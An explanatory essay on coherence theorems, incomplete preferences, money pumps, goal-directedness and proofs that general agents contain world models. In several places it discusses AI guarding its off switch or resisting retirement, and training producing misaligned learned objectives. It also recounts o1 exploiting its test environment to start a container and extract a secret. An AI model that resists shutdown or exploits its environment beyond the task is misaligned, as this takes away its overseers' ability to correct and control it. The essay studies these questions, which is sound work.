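### A committee that signs contracts

An agent with gaps resembles a committee in which every member has a veto. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, once used this comparison to argue that gaps are harmless. He later changed his mind, and John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that a system with gaps can do better by committing itself to more complete preferences. They imagine sharing a pizza, with these utilities:

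| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David swap their pizza for another only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

Suppose that on half the days they have a mushroom pizza and someone offers them anchovy, and on the other half they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. With the vetoes, they always keep what they have. David's expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and John's is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If they sign a contract in advance to give up both vetoes, they will have anchovy on half the days and pepperoni on the other half. David's expected utility rises to 2.5 and John's to 2.

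If they start with anchovy on 80% of days, however, David won't sign, because his expected utility would fall from 2.6 to 2.2. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. John always gives up his veto, and David gives up his with a probability of one in four. The 20% of days that started with mushroom switch to anchovy, and on average another 20% switch from anchovy to pepperoni. Anchovy is as common as before, pepperoni has replaced mushroom, and each man's expected utility rises by 0.2.

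Wentworth and Lorell claim that a deal like this is possible whenever a system prefers one option to another and has no preference between a third option and either of them. Once no such set of three options is left, some utility function fits the system's choices. They acknowledge several weak points in the argument. For example, the members think about the future when they sign but ignore it when they trade, and must agree about how likely each offer is.

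Part of the loss comes from the veto itself. When the committee has no preference between two options, it keeps what it has, whereas an agent using Petersen's rule may choose either. If that agent knows it can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, it won't keep the mushroom pizza, even without a contract, because it prefers pepperoni.

The example with two kinds of day is harder, because the committee can never make both swaps with the same pizza. On a mushroom day it can swap mushroom for anchovy, and on an anchovy day it can swap anchovy for pepperoni. It doesn't rank the two toppings in either swap. Yet if it always swaps, its overall chance of getting anchovy stays the same, and its chance of getting mushroom is replaced by an equal chance of getting pepperoni.

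In cases like this, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that the agent must prefer the gamble with the better overall chances. Other philosophers disagree, because keeping every pizza is guaranteed not to bring about an outcome that the agent likes less. If Francis and Gustafsson are right, a committee that never swaps is making a mistake. But it can correct the mistake by deciding in advance what to do on each kind of day, which Petersen's rule already requires. David and John both prefer the plan of always swapping to that of never swapping, so the rule excludes never swapping.

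Gaps do cause another problem with gambles. Under a principle Lederman calls Negative Dominance, an agent that prefers one gamble to another must prefer at least one possible result of the first to at least one possible result of the second. The principle holds for complete preferences, but Lederman proves that if an agent has gaps across a rich enough range of options, the principle conflicts with independence and other plausible axioms.

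The contract argument may be more convincing for training than for the finished agent. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer or a training process could do the planning, preparing a short-sighted agent for the offers it will meet. Such an agent can't use Petersen's rule to catch opportunities it doesn't foresee, so training it to favour one of two unranked options could help. How much this helps depends on the offers. Suppose half the time choosing B would lead to A+, and half the time choosing A would lead to an improved B. Whichever option the agent is trained to favour, it misses the improvement half the time, just as it would if it chose at random.

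### Do the gaps close over time?

An agent that keeps its later choices in line with its earlier ones might fill in a little more of its ranking with each decision, until it behaves exactly like an agent with complete preferences. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern. He answers it by distinguishing what an agent may choose from what it does choose. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, which are equally far away in different directions. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can predict where it will end up. But it was free to go either way, and walking towards the hay doesn't show that it prefers hay.

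In a comment on Petersen's post, Wentworth objected that the agent still completes its preferences in effect, only at the start, because it picks a plan and then acts as though it had complete preferences that fit that plan. People who want an AI to leave its off switch alone care about what it does, and this agent might pick a plan that involves guarding the switch. Petersen replied that the set of initially acceptable plans still matters, because it shows which outcomes the agent doesn't mind exchanging for one another.

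Wentworth seems right about a single AI with one long plan, since its behaviour will fit some complete ranking. But a second copy of the same AI might choose a different plan, and might still do so if someone added a dollar to the payoff of the first copy's plan. An observer who inferred a fixed ranking from the first copy's behaviour would predict the second copy's behaviour badly.

Gaps can really close when an agent meets options it hadn't thought of. Suppose it traded A+ for the album, expecting no more trades, and a trader then offers to swap the egg for the album. Petersen extends his rule to cover such surprises, and it then requires the agent to keep the album, even though the agent doesn't rank the two. If the trader offers the egg and two dollars, the agent may choose either, because it has never turned down anything better than that.

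Petersen proves that some freedom of this kind always remains if the options fall into separate classes, with every pair comparable inside a class and no pair comparable across classes. However many choices the agent faces, it can still choose arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are classes. The proof doesn't cover chance events. The egg and the album may not meet its condition, because if adding a million dollars to the egg would settle the choice, the album is comparable with some versions of the egg and not with others. The theorem fits better when no bonus could make the options comparable, as with the outcomes Thornley hopes to train AI to leave unranked, in which it shuts down at different times.

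### A pump that forces the agent

Gustafsson agrees that the simple pump fails. His defence of completeness rests on a different one, the Precaution Money Pump, which he thinks compels the agent to pay. The agent starts with the egg and knows that it will get up to four offers, each of which ends the dealings if it accepts:

1. It can pay $1 to keep the egg.
2. If it refuses, it can pay $2 to keep the egg.
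3. If it refuses again, it can swap the egg for the album at no charge.
4. If it refuses a third time, it can swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

If the AI refuses all four offers, it keeps the egg and pays nothing. A small fee on either item doesn't make it prefer the other, so it has no preference between the album and the egg with a $2 fee, or between the egg and the album with a $1 fee.

At the last offer, the agent might therefore accept or refuse. At the third offer, accepting gives it the album for free. Refusing might leave it with the album and a fee, which is worse, and can't give it anything it prefers to the free album, so a cautious agent accepts. At the second offer, it might then choose either the free album or the egg with a $2 fee. Refusing the first offer might therefore leave it with the egg and a $2 fee, and can't lead to anything it prefers to the egg with a $1 fee.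 So it pays the dollar, even though it could have kept the egg for nothing.

An agent with Thornley's policy doesn't pay. If it has refused to pay $1 to keep the egg, it won't later pay $2 to keep it, and if it has refused the free album, it won't later pay $1 for it. It can see that refusing the first offer will leave it with either the egg or the album for free, so refusing is now the cautious choice.

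Gustafsson would reject the policy. He thinks a choice should depend only on the options still available, and that an option the agent has already turned down is a sunk cost. He also rejects resolute choice as an escape from circular preferences, but this policy is less demanding than resolute choice, because an agent with gaps in its preferences consults its past only when those preferences don't settle the choice. Even if Gustafsson is right that a fully rational agent wouldn't do this, a program easily can, and it won't lose money as a result.

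### Memory, foresight and commitment

To follow either rule, the agent needs a record of what it has turned down, or of the plan it chose. An AI that runs as many separate copies doesn't automatically have one. One copy could swap A+ for B, and another, with no record of the first trade, could swap B for A. A shared log would prevent this.

Foresight matters more, because both rules protect an agent only from losses it could have foreseen. Petersen notes that even an agent with complete preferences can accept one option and then discover that it missed a better one. But the less an agent can foresee, the stronger Wentworth and Lorell's case for settling its preferences in advance.

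An agent that can make binding commitments could sign a contract to complete its preferences, but it could equally well commit itself to a plan and leave the gaps in its preferences as they are. It may have little reason to defend the gaps, though. If further training gave it a preference for the album over the egg, it would start choosing the album every time, which is acceptable by its present standards. Gaps could therefore disappear without the agent wanting or resisting the change.

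Work from 2025 and 2026 hasn't overturned Petersen's results. Petersen has a paper on dynamic choice without completeness forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*, and the 2026 money pump argument against agents that dislike unknown odds assumes complete preferences. The threat of sure losses is therefore a weak reason to expect complete preferences in an AI with a good memory and reasonable foresight. Pressure from training remains a possible reason, which experiments would have to test.

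Those experiments may be difficult to interpret. Ribeiro and Cajueiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, show that testing whether someone's choices fit a preference becomes computationally hard when the preference may be incomplete and the researcher can't control which options the person chooses from. Developers are better placed with their own AI because they can pick the options, repeat the same choice many times, and check whether adding a dollar to one option changes the choice.

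## If any behaviour can count as maximising utility, what would push AI towards goals?

An AI whose preferences satisfied all four axioms might still pursue no goal in the wider world. Rohin Shah argued this in 2018, starting from the fact that any behaviour fits some utility function. He concluded that the dangers people associate with expected utility maximisers come from goal-directed systems, and that coherence theorems don't imply that a capable AI must be goal-directed. If Shah is right, anyone who expects AI to have goals needs another reason, and people have offered several.

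### A robot that only twitches

Shah's best-known example is a robot that does nothing but twitch. Let h stand for everything that has happened up to some moment, and let π(h) be the twitch that the robot's program produces next. A utility function can rank whole histories H, from the robot's first moment to its last:

U(H) = 1 if the robot did π(h) at every moment in H when it acted, and U(H) = 0 otherwise.

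The robot always does what its program produces, so its utility is 1 whatever happens around it. No other program could score higher, so the robot perfectly maximises expected utility. Nobody can exploit it, because every history it brings about is already as good as possible by this standard. If someone unplugs it at noon, the shorter history also scores 1, so it has no reason to resist.

The same construction works for a chess champion or a bottle cap. Grace gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller is back where they started with less money, but nobody has cheated them if they wanted to see Paris. Omohundro's agent that drives in circles between three cities might likewise enjoy the drive. So even if we know that an AI maximises expected utility, we can't predict what it will do until we know what its utility depends on. Unlike Shah's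 robot, one that wanted to twitch as many times as possible would have a reason to guard its power supply.

Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), accepts the logic but thinks it misses a connection. What matters to him is whether treating a system as a maximiser is a good way to predict it. One could predict a chess program's next move by working through its code on paper, but it is much quicker to ask what one would play in order to win. With the twitching robot it is the other way round. A program that modelled the world, worked out the results of every possible twitch and picked the one with the highest U would be far longer than a program that just printed "twitch", and no more accurate. Fernandez suggests that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour treats it as a maximiser. (Which program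 is shortest depends on the programming language, but the choice of language changes the lengths by at most a fixed amount.)

Shah answered that many people without technical training predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptop wants something, yet they shouldn't worry that it will take over the world. This is a good objection to judging by what is easiest for a particular observer. It is weaker against the shortest-program test, since a copy of the laptop's software would predict it better than any story about its goals. Another commenter raised a more practical problem: you have to work out how a proposed AI would behave before you can tell whether it is best modelled as a maximiser, and by then you could check directly whether it would deceive people. So Fernandez's definition may describe a finished AI well, but it doesn't tell us whether to expect the next one to be goal-directed.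 Shah thought the reply was compatible with his own view, because he wanted people to base their arguments on goal-directedness rather than utility maximisation.

### Caring only about results

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) respond to the claim that any behaviour fits some utility function by limiting what utility may depend on. In their theorem, utility depends only on the state of the world at a final time T, not on what the agent does before then. The agent knows exactly what state the world is in and what each action will lead to.

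Suppose a robot can roll between a kitchen, a hall and a garage, reaching any of them within a minute, and its utility depends only on which room it is in at 5 p.m. Whichever room it starts in, it just twitches on the spot. If staying in the kitchen is optimal, the kitchen must have at least as much utility as the hall. If staying in the hall is also optimal, the hall must have at least as much utility as the kitchen. The same reasoning applies to the garage, so the robot can count as maximising utility only if all three rooms have equal utility.

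The general proof works backwards from the end. Let V_t(s) be the best final value that the agent can still reach from state s at time t. Then V_T(s) = v(s), and at earlier times

V_t(s) = max V_{t+1}(s′), over all states s′ that the agent can reach from s in one step.

An optimal agent always moves to a state with the highest V. Suppose that at some time it would pick x over y from one state, but y over x from another. Then V(x) = V(y), so the final states it reaches from x and from y must also be equally valuable. If a chain of such equalities links all the final states, the agent's behaviour is optimal only if every final state has the same value. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that without such a chain the behaviour is optimal for some values that aren't all equal.

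The proof involves no trader or money pump. It also works if the agent makes small mistakes. If each choice is within ε of the best one, an agent can pick x over y in one place and y over x in another only if V(x) and V(y) differ by no more than ε. But the proof fails if the agent is unsure what state the world is in, as anything that acts outside a simulation normally is.

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence restricts behaviour when an agent is steering towards results far from its present decision. If earlier steps can have value of their own, every policy is again optimal for something, as Shah said. A commenter on the theorem asked why anyone should expect AI to come from the restricted set of agents it covers. The theorem gives no reason to expect this, because it assumes that only final states matter. Some sensible systems also fall outside that set. A housekeeping program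 told to leave every room as it found it will keep a red room red and a blue room blue, even if it could repaint them. Under the theorem it counts as indifferent between colours, but its owner would say that it was working properly.

### Utility that depends on actions

Two trading programs show how useful a system of this other sort could be. The first program's only goal is its profit at the end of the day. The second makes the trade the first would have made if that trade is legal, and otherwise makes no trade. Suppose that in one day the first program makes 990 legal trades with an average profit of $10 and ten illegal trades with an average profit of $200. It earns $11,900, and the second earns $9,900.

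The second program gave up $2,000 in profit, but it can still be maximising utility. Its utility function can be like the twitching robot's, with a value of 1 for every history in which it follows its rule and 0 for every other. Its preferences are coherent, and it does its job well. It also has no reason to stop someone from switching it off at lunchtime, or to lobby for looser laws so that it can trade more. A utility function over histories can even include rules that refer to the past, such as never being the first to break an agreement.

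This shows that coherent, useful agents needn't care only about outcomes, but not that anyone will build them. A developer can measure a day's profit every evening, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal, so it is easier to train a program on profit. The second program also depends on someone having built or simulated the first. And training that rewards results will remove policies that waste money going in circles, even if those policies would maximise some strange utility function over histories. These are decent reasons to expect AI to care about outcomes, but they come from how people train AI, not from the axioms.

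### Would a weak goal grow stronger?

Grace agrees with Shah that coherence is logically compatible with any behaviour. But she thinks logical compatibility is the wrong test, because coherence could make some behaviours more likely than others without ruling any out. She also points out that whether a system is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs that actually produce its behaviour, not on whether an observer can invent a utility function for it.

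In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts an upgrade to $7, which adds morning classes, and finally takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes, when the original $5 membership allowed visits at any time. An outsider could say that the program just likes accepting offers. But if it is actually driven by a preference for the user to have a gym, a better gym and more money, and it weighs these differently each time it compares two offers, then it is failing by its own standards. The program might correct this itself, if it can, or its developers might, or customers might switch to a rival that wastes less of their money.

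Grace expects such corrections to make a system more goal-directed. An agent that is indifferent between giving ten blue balls for a red one, giving fifteen, or giving any number in between is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated desire. Its new preferences will be much like the old ones but will conflict less, and it will get more of what it wants because it no longer undoes its own work. A company with conflicting priorities wastes effort in a similar way when it keeps replacing its chief executive with someone who wants different things.

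Whether this pressure would change a particular system depends on several other things. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which Grace was the main author, gives four conditions for a system to reform itself:

- It can detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if the problem lies in how many of its preferences fit together.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough to make the problem a priority.
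- The prospect of loss motivates it to become coherent. It could instead conclude that losing money is fine, since each of the trades was good.
- It is able to change its own preferences.

AI Impacts adds that the pressure could be too weak to matter in many cases. Grace notes that humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years, and make inconsistent choices in Allais's paradox, for example. She doesn't treat this as decisive for AI, because well-designed machines have quickly done other things that took human evolution a very long time.

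Grace's argument also assumes that the system starts with preferences about outcomes. Consider an office assistant with two rules, never to interrupt a meeting and always to report a security breach at once. These conflict when a breach happens during a meeting. The assistant could become more coherent by putting the second rule first, without coming any closer to pursuing security as a goal. The pressure she describes probably makes a system better at whatever it already does, so it would strengthen a weak goal but would not usually turn a rule into a goal.

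Developers can also put pressure on an AI that is already coherent. Grace imagines an AI that will pay $15 for a red ball on Tuesdays but only $10 on other days. Its preferences are consistent because it values the balls more on Tuesdays. But an owner who refuses to pay more than $13 will be annoyed when it buys one for $15, and will have a reason to fix it. How goal-directed the AI becomes then depends on what the owner wants from it.

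### Which flaws would an AI remove?

The simplest example of self-correction, from a commenter on Krueger's post, is an agent that is certain 51 is prime but doesn't pass the error on to its successor. The commenter thought that preferences could disappear in a similar way. An AI might, for example, hate any future in which someone prints a certain meaningless string of characters. Nobody would print the string by accident, so the only likely reason to print it would be to blackmail the AI. If the AI deletes the preference, blackmailers lose their reason to print the string, and it almost certainly never appears.

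*Why will an AGI be rational?* generalises this. It describes a system that modifies itself repeatedly until it no longer wants to change, and suggests that most such end points are rational. Its example is hyperbolic discounting, a way of devaluing the future that makes an agent change its mind as time passes. Suppose an agent divides any reward by one plus the number of days it must wait. It prefers $100 today to $150 tomorrow, which is worth only $75 to it now. But it prefers $150 in 31 days (worth $4.69) to $100 in 30 days (worth $3.23). It can foresee that in 30 days it will take the $100, and it would like to prevent this, so it has a reason to rewrite itself to be more patient.

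An AI could also reach a stable end point that isn't rational, for example because it is strongly averse to editing its own flaws. *Why will an AGI be rational?* dismisses such cases as artificial and rare. But being rare among possible end points doesn't show how often real systems will reach them, and a developer might choose an unusual starting point on purpose.

Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* gives a better account of which flaws would survive. An AI that is improving itself would probably learn to understand general relativity, or stop crashing when it sees a picture of a dolphin, because these weaknesses get in the way of almost anything it might be doing. But an AI that wants paperclips would keep wanting them, for the same kind of reason that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. He can foresee what he would do after taking it. An AI's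 starting probabilities can persist as well, since an agent that trusts them will want its copies to have them too. This complicates the case of 51, because the error disappears if the agent writes a new reasoner from scratch but stays if the agent copies its own starting beliefs.

Short-sightedness is another flaw that might survive. A second commenter on Krueger's post imagines an AI that only cares about the next hour. If it builds a successor at noon, it will build one that forever cares about the hour from noon to one o'clock. The successor's goal stays fixed as time passes, but the successor is no more concerned about the long term than the original AI was. Krueger replied that a completely short-sighted AI, which considers only its current decision, would have no reason to build a successor at all.

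So self-correction mostly preserves whatever the AI uses to decide what counts as an error. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect advanced AI to be extremely dangerous, accept this in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that an AI will fix its flaws according to its own idea of a flaw. It might even remove something people would like it to keep, such as humanlike curiosity, which it could replace with a calculation of how much each piece of information was worth.

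Self-correction could favour goals if an AI has several conflicting inclinations and one of them is about the future state of the world. Another commenter on Krueger's post thought that this inclination might win out, though he didn't think it was guaranteed. A plausible reason is that wanting a certain future gives an AI a motive to edit its other inclinations, whereas a rule about how to behave now usually gives it no such motive. This depends on the AI already having such a goal and being able to edit itself.

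AI models haven't always been good even at noticing a mistake, which is the first step. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted errors in the output of 14 language models and found that, on average, they failed 64.5% of the time to correct mistakes that they could correct when a user made them. These were mistakes in text, which are much easier to define than mistakes in preferences. Models have improved a great deal since then.

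### What training might find

A developer might also create a goal-seeking AI by accident. Training a neural network means adjusting its internal numbers, often billions of them, until it performs well. The developer chooses how to score performance but not how the network achieves a good score. Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) that training could produce a network that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, and that this objective might differ from the one the developer intended.

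The strongest argument Krueger knows of that training would push AI towards goals is that the simplest solution to a sufficiently complex task may be a process that works out how to solve it, and training tends to find simple solutions. For example, a program that has to find its way around mazes on a 10-by-10 grid could store the best next move for every combination of starting square and exit. That takes 100 × 99 = 9,900 entries for one maze and 9.9 million for a thousand mazes. Or it could contain a short search routine and the instruction to reach the exit, which would work for any maze. But if the exit was always behind a green door during training, the program might instead learn the instruction "reach the green door".

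Krueger thought this picture was broadly correct. It is a better reason than coherence to expect something like a goal inside an AI, because it explains where the goal would come from. But training favours other things besides simplicity. Searching takes time whenever the program runs, and a network with a fixed amount of computation per answer may do better with shortcuts. Real networks could easily combine a little search with many memorised responses.

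A search also needn't concern the wider world. The maze program looks for a path through the maze and stops when it finds one. It doesn't try to get easier mazes. A commenter on Krueger's post observed that a system can identify a promising action without taking it. Some theorems suggest that competence across many tasks requires a world model, but even a very good world model doesn't determine what an AI uses it for. To conclude that an AI with an internal search will pursue outcomes in the world, one must also assume that training rewarded it for changing the world or that its objective happened to cover the wider world.

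### Does skill at long tasks bring wanting with it?

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares (2023) argues that training for difficult work makes that extra step very likely. He says an AI "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. This definition concerns only behaviour. A blender doesn't want to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start to talk as if it did.

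Soares's examples of long tasks include new large-scale engineering projects and long series of books with a lot of foreshadowing. Something unexpected always happens during such work, and whoever is doing it has to notice, find a way round and get back on course. Soares defines wanting as this same behaviour, so he thought it no coincidence that the AI models of 2023 were bad at long tasks and didn't seem to want much. He described his point as almost a tautology.

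His critics in the comments accepted the definition but thought he concluded too much from it. Suppose someone asks a language model how to achieve X given everything that has gone wrong so far, carries out its suggestion, and asks again. Together they can finish a long project. The model adapts its suggestions to every obstacle, but it would do the same for the opposite goal if the user asked. One critic compared this to a short-sighted employee whose manager looks after the long term. Another doubted that design work requires as much steering as carrying out a plan. Even foreshadowing may need only two ordinary steps, deciding what will happen later and writing the earlier chapters with that in mind.

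Some evidence links adaptability to skill. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025), AI models' scores on a simple test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with their scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. Three other simple tests had correlations above 0.8. This is what Soares would predict. But better models tend to do better on most tests, so high correlations are easy to find. The test also measured adaptability at tasks the researchers had set.

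Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument in the third chapter of their book. In its online resources, they define wanting as behaviour that reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, and they expect AI that can do sufficiently impressive things to behave this way. Their main example is o1, a 2024 OpenAI model, which took a hacking test where it had to get a secret piece of text from another program. That program had failed to start, but o1 found an opening in the system running the test and used it to start a new copy, with a command to reveal the text. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, they stress that OpenAI had trained o1 to solve puzzles in general, not to hack. They also argue that tenacity is useful even when the target is slightly off. Early humans who worked hard for a hot meal or a sharper axe did well, although neither goal was the same as having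 descendants.

The o1 case is good evidence that persistence learned on one kind of problem carries over to another, but o1 was pursuing text that the testers had asked it to find. Yudkowsky and Soares summarise the chapter as being about AI that takes its own initiative and pursues its own ends, which is a stronger claim than their definition of wanting. An AI that tenaciously pursued whatever goal its user gave it would fit the definition without having any ends of its own. The stronger claim also depends on their argument that training instils slightly wrong targets along with the tenacity. The maze program that heads for green doors shows how this could happen, but it isn't evidence of how often it does.

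Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the book offers too little empirical evidence for its case. All three work at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post drawn from the book's supplement, goes further and argues that the evidence is against the book's case. He thought Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, was already the kind of AI the theory covers, yet he saw no sign that it would try to hack Anthropic to avoid being retired. He thought the problems language models did have were mostly of other kinds. This counts against the idea that any capable AI will start to protect its goals, but Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a 2025 model was not yet capable enough.

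### Why people build agents

The remaining pressure would lead people to build agents deliberately. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen considers a proposal to build only "tool" AI, which gives information and leaves all action to humans. He thinks this won't last, and his first reason is economic. An AI that acts for itself will outcompete one that has to wait for a person. Suppose a program proposes 2,000 small actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one. The checking would take almost 17 hours, about two people's full working days, and the program would spend most of its time waiting.

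Branwen's other reason is that agents will be better at thinking. An AI that can choose its own actions can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem, when to look something up and which experiment to run. A tool that can use only what its users give it will learn more slowly. If this is right, even developers who want only accurate answers will have a reason to build agents.

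Shah's own explanation of why AI will probably be goal-directed is similar. People have goals, so a person and the tool they use already form a goal-directed system. Branwen argues that competition will push people to hand over more and more of the pursuit of those goals to the machine.

The forecast has held up well on this point. As of December 2026, AI models routinely work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Customers could have used the same models only to answer questions, but many chose to let them act, and developers trained the models to do so.

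This success makes the other pressures harder to test. Developers reward their models for finishing long tasks, so when a model persists despite obstacles, its persistence could come from that reward, from a general tendency of capable systems to acquire goals, or from both. The spread of agents also doesn't show that their preferences have become more coherent, because a customer who wants working code has little reason to care whether the agent has consistent preferences about unrelated things, such as fruit.

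Demand doesn't favour every kind of goal either. A company that hires a coding agent wants it to get past a failed test, but doesn't want it to carry on after the company cancels the project, or to take over another team's computers to finish sooner. Commercial pressure therefore favours agents that persist at a task but have no goals beyond it, at least where customers can see the difference. The best evidence for Krueger's thesis, that rationality grows with capability itself, would be a system that keeps pursuing a goal after its task ends, or pursues one beyond the task, when its developers neither wanted nor rewarded this.

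## Does competence across many tasks require a world model and planning?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that a machine could behave intelligently just by sensing and reacting, without an internal model of the world, because the world is its own best model. Krueger's imagined "grey goo" works like this. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that, in the setting they study, any agent that can handle a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model, whatever its design.

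### What the theorem says

The theorem concerns a simplified world with a finite number of states. At each step the agent sees the world's exact state and picks one of at least two actions. The probabilities of the possible next states depend only on the current state and the action, and they never change. The agent can get from any state to any other. P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and a world model is a set of estimates of P with limited error.

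The agent is a policy, a rule that determines the next action from a goal and everything that has happened so far. A simple goal is to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of simple goals to be met in order, and a compound goal is met by completing any one of several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs on a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

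The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate. If the best policy would succeed 60% of the time and δ is 0.2, the agent must succeed at least 48% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that for any n above 1, someone who knows only the agent's policy can work out an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with

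|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If a transition has a probability of 0.35, an agent that is perfect up to depth 41 must contain an estimate of that probability within 0.11 of the truth. If the agent's failure rate is 0.2, the limit on the error is 0.12. At depth 401, a perfect agent's limit is 0.034, and an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 has the same limit at depth 4,001. So an agent that does badly at very long tasks can still need a more accurate model than one that is perfect at short tasks. When the depth n is large and the failure rate δ is small, the error shrinks faster than these limits suggest, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

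The guarantee is weak for rare events. If something happens once in 1,000 attempts, the error bound for a perfect agent at depth 41 is 0.007, seven times the probability itself, so the agent could be good at all its tasks and still know almost nothing about a rare accident.

The theorem doesn't assume that the agent satisfies any of the axioms of expected utility theory. Unlike in Savage's theorem, where an agent's beliefs can be false, the agent's estimates here have to match the real world, because an agent that acted on inaccurate ones would fail too often.

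### How to read a probability from an agent's choices

Suppose a delivery robot has to get through a stiff gate, which opens on 35% of pushes. A researcher who doesn't know this figure can find it by offering the robot a compound goal. It can either turn left and then push the gate 20 times, with the gate opening at most k times, or turn right and then push it 20 times, with the gate opening more than k times. The robot can't do both, and its first turn shows which it has chosen. (Each push counts as two simple goals and the turn as one, so the depth is 41.) The chances of success are as follows:

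| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 75% | Right |
| 6 | 42% | 58% | Right |
| 7 | 60% | 40% | Left |
| 8 | 76% | 24% | Left |

The researcher raises k from 0 and notes where the robot first turns left. For a perfect robot this is at 7. The procedure subtracts a half and divides by the number of pushes, so the estimate is 6.5/20 = 0.325. A robot with a failure rate of 0.2 must also first turn left at 7. If it turned left at 6, it would have a 42% chance of success when it needs at least 47%. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could first turn left at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate would be between 0.275 and 0.375.

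The researcher can recover the whole model by repeating this for every transition, without looking inside the robot. Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random world with 20 states and five actions, using agents trained on between 500 and 10,000 random steps. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of depth 300. For agents trained on 500 steps, it only fell from 0.171 to 0.155, presumably because they had little knowledge to recover. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked well on average.

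However, these agents built an explicit model from their experience and used it to plan, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model the agent is known to have. It doesn't test whether a network trained without an explicit model learns a model anyway. The argument relies on the proof for that claim.

The theorem gives no useful limit for goals of depth 1, and a second theorem shows why. An agent that cares only about the next step needs to know which action is most likely to produce the result it wants, but not how likely that is. If pushing and pulling the gate work equally often, a robot that always pushes does as well as possible whether the gate opens 1% or 99% of the time, so nobody could work out the probability from its behaviour. An agent needs a model for tasks with several steps, where it has to weigh one uncertain sequence against another.

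### Agents that guess, forget and specialise

Real agents often act partly at random and can't see everything. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to both cases. Randomness weakens the guarantee. At a failure rate of 0.2, a robot that can randomise might start to favour turning left at 6, 7 or 8, and the guaranteed limit on the error with 20 pushes rises from 0.12 to 0.23. The proof requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent with that rate could toss a coin for every compound goal and reveal nothing.

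The extension to partial observation is odder than it sounds, because the goals still refer to the true state of the world even if the agent can't see it. Since there is no deadline, a blind robot could wander at random until it had pushed the gate 20 times, and it might never find out that it had achieved its goal. It only has to know which way to turn at the start. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent that saw the same thing everywhere could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false. Goyal and Yadav come closer to the practical question in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*. They show that a capable agent must be able to predict its observations, provided that episodes can restart so that a researcher can probe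 it repeatedly.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough if the agent doesn't randomise. The agent can be offered a choice between aiming for the gate to open r times in a row and aiming for it to stay shut s times in a row. A perfect robot would rather aim for the gate to stay shut twice (42%) than open once (35%), but would rather aim for it to open once than stay shut three times (27%). Those two choices show that the probability of the gate opening is between 0.32 and 0.38.

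Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that an agent does well on average across a set of tests, and derives what it must remember. Suppose a closed gate looks the same whether or not a robot has unlocked it, but opens on 90% of pushes if unlocked and 10% if locked. A robot that remembers whether it unlocked the gate can correctly predict the result of the next push 90% of the time. If the two cases are equally common, a robot that doesn't remember will be right half the time, or 44% less often. An agent that does well on average across such tests must therefore have a memory that distinguishes the two cases. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) covers a related case, in which an agent has to infer from experience how its world works and can keep that knowledge only in memory.

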